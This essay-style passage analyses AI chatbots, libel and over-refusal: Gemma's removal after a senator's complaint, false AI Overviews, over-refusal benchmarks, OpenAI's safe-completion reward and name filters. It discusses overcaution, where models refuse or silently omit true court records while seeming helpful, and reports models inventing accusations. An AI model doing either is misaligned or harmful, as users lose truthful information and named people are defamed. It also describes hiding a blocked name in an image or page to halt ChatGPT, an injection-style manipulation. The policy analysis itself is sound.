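Gemma is a Google language model that anyone can download and run. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. When asked whether Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been accused of rape, Gemma answered that during a 1987 state senate campaign, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* quotes Blackburn as saying that none of this was true and that even the year was wrong, since she had run in 1998.

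Blackburn published her letter to Google's chief executive on a Friday. A few hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). According to Outlook Business, Google said that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model built for developers. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to it.

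Libel was part of the argument, since Blackburn accused the model of defamation and Google already faced Starbuck's suit. But as a senator she would have to prove actual malice, and Google could have reduced the risk by blocking questions about her. Politics better explains how quickly Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio. In her office's statement, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Blackburn accused Google of a long history of "targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives." Starbuck, who couldn't call Google's executives before a Senate committee, had made similar complaints since 2023 without getting a Google model withdrawn.

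The public lost little when Google took Gemma off the site. Google is probably right that people shouldn't use a small model without search to look up a senator's past. Still, it removed the whole model because of one kind of question, which it could afford to do because Gemma brought in little money there.

Google has treated AI Overviews very differently, and kept showing them after it failed to end Starbuck's case early. Jimmy Keene's amended complaint alleges that Google showed false Overviews about him until at least late September 2026, a year after his case reached federal court. Bot Mutiny reports that when someone asked about Keene's net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth."

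Keene got more answers after he complained, the opposite of the prediction. Google had reason not to switch Overviews off, since they are part of its main business, but that doesn't explain why it did not block Keene's name, which would have taken almost no effort. Google may not want to start a list of blocked names that thousands of other people would ask to join, or the complaints may not have reached anyone who could add a filter. Either way, the evidence for silence after threats comes mostly from one company's list of names.

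### What over-refusal tests miss

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by asking a model harmless questions that sound dangerous and counting how many it declines. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 such questions, including how to "kill" (stop) a Python program. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 machine-generated questions. XSTest includes a small group of questions about public figures, but both tests mainly measure whether alarming words make a model refuse.

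A model could get a perfect score on such a test even if the product built on it refused to discuss many known criminals. Researchers often test models through the API, and Ars Technica found that the name filter did not affect OpenAI's API. A researcher who asked about Brian Hood through the API would have gotten an answer and recorded no refusal.

A researcher could test for libel caution by asking about people with documented court findings against them, some of whom had publicly complained about a chatbot and some of whom hadn't. The researcher would ask the same questions about each person in the consumer product and through the API. If the consumer product declined to answer far more often about the people who had complained, that would be good evidence for the prediction. An equal rate would be evidence against it, as long as the two groups were equally well documented.

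The most detailed recent results come from OpenAI's attempt to move away from refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. The new method evaluates the model's answer instead. The model can answer fully, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline with a reason and alternatives.

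During training, one grading model scores each answer's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and collected four answers to each. A hard refusal scored 1 out of 4 for helpfulness. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than a point, presumably because an explanation or a safer suggestion replaced "I can't help with that". On benign prompts, the gain was small but statistically significant. This smaller gain is the relevant one for over-refusal, which concerns benign prompts.

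OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, an older model with refusal training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

OpenAI designed safe completions for questions such as how to ignite fireworks, where a detailed answer could be dangerous. Yuan and colleagues' list of topics includes wrongdoing, hate speech and private data, but not libel. The method could still suit questions about accusations, if the safety score measured the right thing.

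Suppose a homeowner asks a model whether a contractor has cheated his customers, and each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. The scores in this example are invented. An unsourced accusation might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. Advice on how to search court records might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model would learn to give the advice.

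Now suppose a court has ordered the contractor to repay six families, and the model has found the judgment. Reporting it should score 1 for helpfulness. If the safety rules penalize only unsupported accusations, it also scores 1 for safety, and the model learns to report the judgment. If they penalize any accusation against a named person, it might score 0.5 for safety. The reward is then 0.5, less than for the vague advice, and the model learns to leave the judgment out. Its answer would look courteous and helpful, and a test that counted refusals would miss the omission. A newspaper lawyer who changed a name to "a local contractor" withheld information from readers in much the same way.

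### Who loses from a block, and when caution is right

Blocking a name does the most damage when the person has power over others. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may refuse to remove information about public figures, whom it generally identifies by a significant online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. That protects information about senators, but a county purchasing chief who takes kickbacks or a contractor who disappears with deposits probably has no such page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge how well the process works.

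A blocked name also affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher with a student called David Mayer who wants help sorting a class list. It also reports that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside put the name in barely legible type inside an image of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Any website owner, including a dishonest contractor, could probably have kept ChatGPT from summarizing a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

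Refusing to discuss someone can even hurt the person the refusal is meant to protect. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on Reddit's conspiracy forum. If a chatbot writes that it can't discuss someone's criminal record, many readers will assume the person has one.

Small developers have more reason to block than large ones, because a checker costs about the same to build however many people use it, and because one suit could close them down. A developer with a tenth of the traffic in the first example earns $1,000 from answers about crimes and faces a 0.5 percent chance of the $1 million suit. With the $2,000 checker, its expected costs are $2,500, more than the answers earn, so it blocks questions that its larger rival can afford to answer.

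Open-weight models such as Google's Gemma run on other people's computers. Google could take Gemma off its website, but it could not add a name filter to copies that people had already downloaded. Developers of these models have to act before release, by training the model to avoid questions about people or by removing people from the training text. Similarly, OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now uses a tool to mask personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in training data for its own models. In the terms used for newspapers, the name filter is a direct chill because it deletes an answer already in progress, while masking is closer to a structural chill.

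Masking is easy to defend for private individuals, though. Models most often get obscure people wrong, few strangers have a good reason to ask about them, and a false answer can ruin the person it describes. There was nothing newsworthy to report about Holmen, so everybody would have been better off if ChatGPT had given no information about him. OpenAI has also promised the Canadian regulators that it will test a rule requiring its models to refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor children who aren't public figures themselves, even when the facts are online. The models would then be withholding true information, but it is hard to think of anyone who needs it.

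The case for caution is much weaker when a private person has a public record. A company could have its model decline to discuss private people by default, but answer when a search finds a court judgment or a reputable report clearly about the same person. The homeowner would then learn about the contractor's six unpaid families, while the model would still decline to answer neighbors who asked about Holmen.

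### Correction, safe harbors and damages caps

A good correction process would make blocks less necessary. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models wrote about them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes two changes the company has since made. After a correction request, OpenAI can make ChatGPT more likely to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned. It can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest of the answer. With that tool, it could have suppressed Hood's supposed conviction and kept the story of how he reported the bribes.

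Search seems to help. In tests OpenAI published alongside GPT-5, the hallucination rate for short biographies was 3.7 percent without browsing and 1.0 percent with it. But those biographies were of notable people, and the products that gave false answers about Keene and the Munich publishers had searched the web.

OpenAI will not correct or block information until it can verify that the information is about the person asking. This prevents people from blocking information about someone else with the same name, but it gives people with common names less protection. The regulators received no figures on how many requests fail at this step. The federal office still considered the correction problem conditionally resolved, based on OpenAI's new measures and its continued search for better ones. OpenAI must also send the regulators quarterly reports on its further commitments.

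A safe harbor, a legal promise that a company can't be sued if it follows certain steps, would give AI companies a stronger reason to handle complaints well. American copyright law protects websites that promptly take down material after a notice, which encourages them to remove it without checking whether the complaint is valid. A libel safe harbor built that way would reward AI companies for blocking names. It should also protect a company that checks a complaint against the public record, reasonably concludes that its answer is true and keeps it, even if a court later disagrees.

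That would fix the legal incentive, but the company would still have to spend $1,000 on an investigation to keep $10 worth of answers. Requiring complainants to supply evidence would lower that cost. Legislators could also require companies to publish how many names they block and the general reasons, which might embarrass a company that blocked too freely.

A cap on what a plaintiff can collect would give companies less reason to block, but if it were too low, they would have no reason to check. In the earlier example, a million questions earn $10,000 and carry a 5 percent chance of a suit. The table shows the company's expected yearly profit from answering them if the checker that cuts this risk tenfold costs $6,000 instead of $2,000.

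| Total cost of a suit | Without the checker | With the checker | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | −$40,000 | −$1,000 | Block the questions |
| $400,000 | −$10,000 | $2,000 | Check and answer |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | Answer without checking |

With these figures, the company checks and answers only when a suit costs between about $133,000 and $800,000. No legislature could find the right range for every product, and the range would shift whenever checkers got cheaper or better.

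A cap on damages also doesn't limit lawyers' fees. If defending a suit costs $900,000, the company in the table will block the questions even when the cap is zero. Courts would have to dismiss weak cases early and cheaply for a cap to make much difference. And a low cap would be unfair to a business that had lost large contracts, as Wolf River Electric says it did. Limiting punitive damages while leaving proven losses uncapped would avoid that and still remove the part of a verdict that is hardest to predict.
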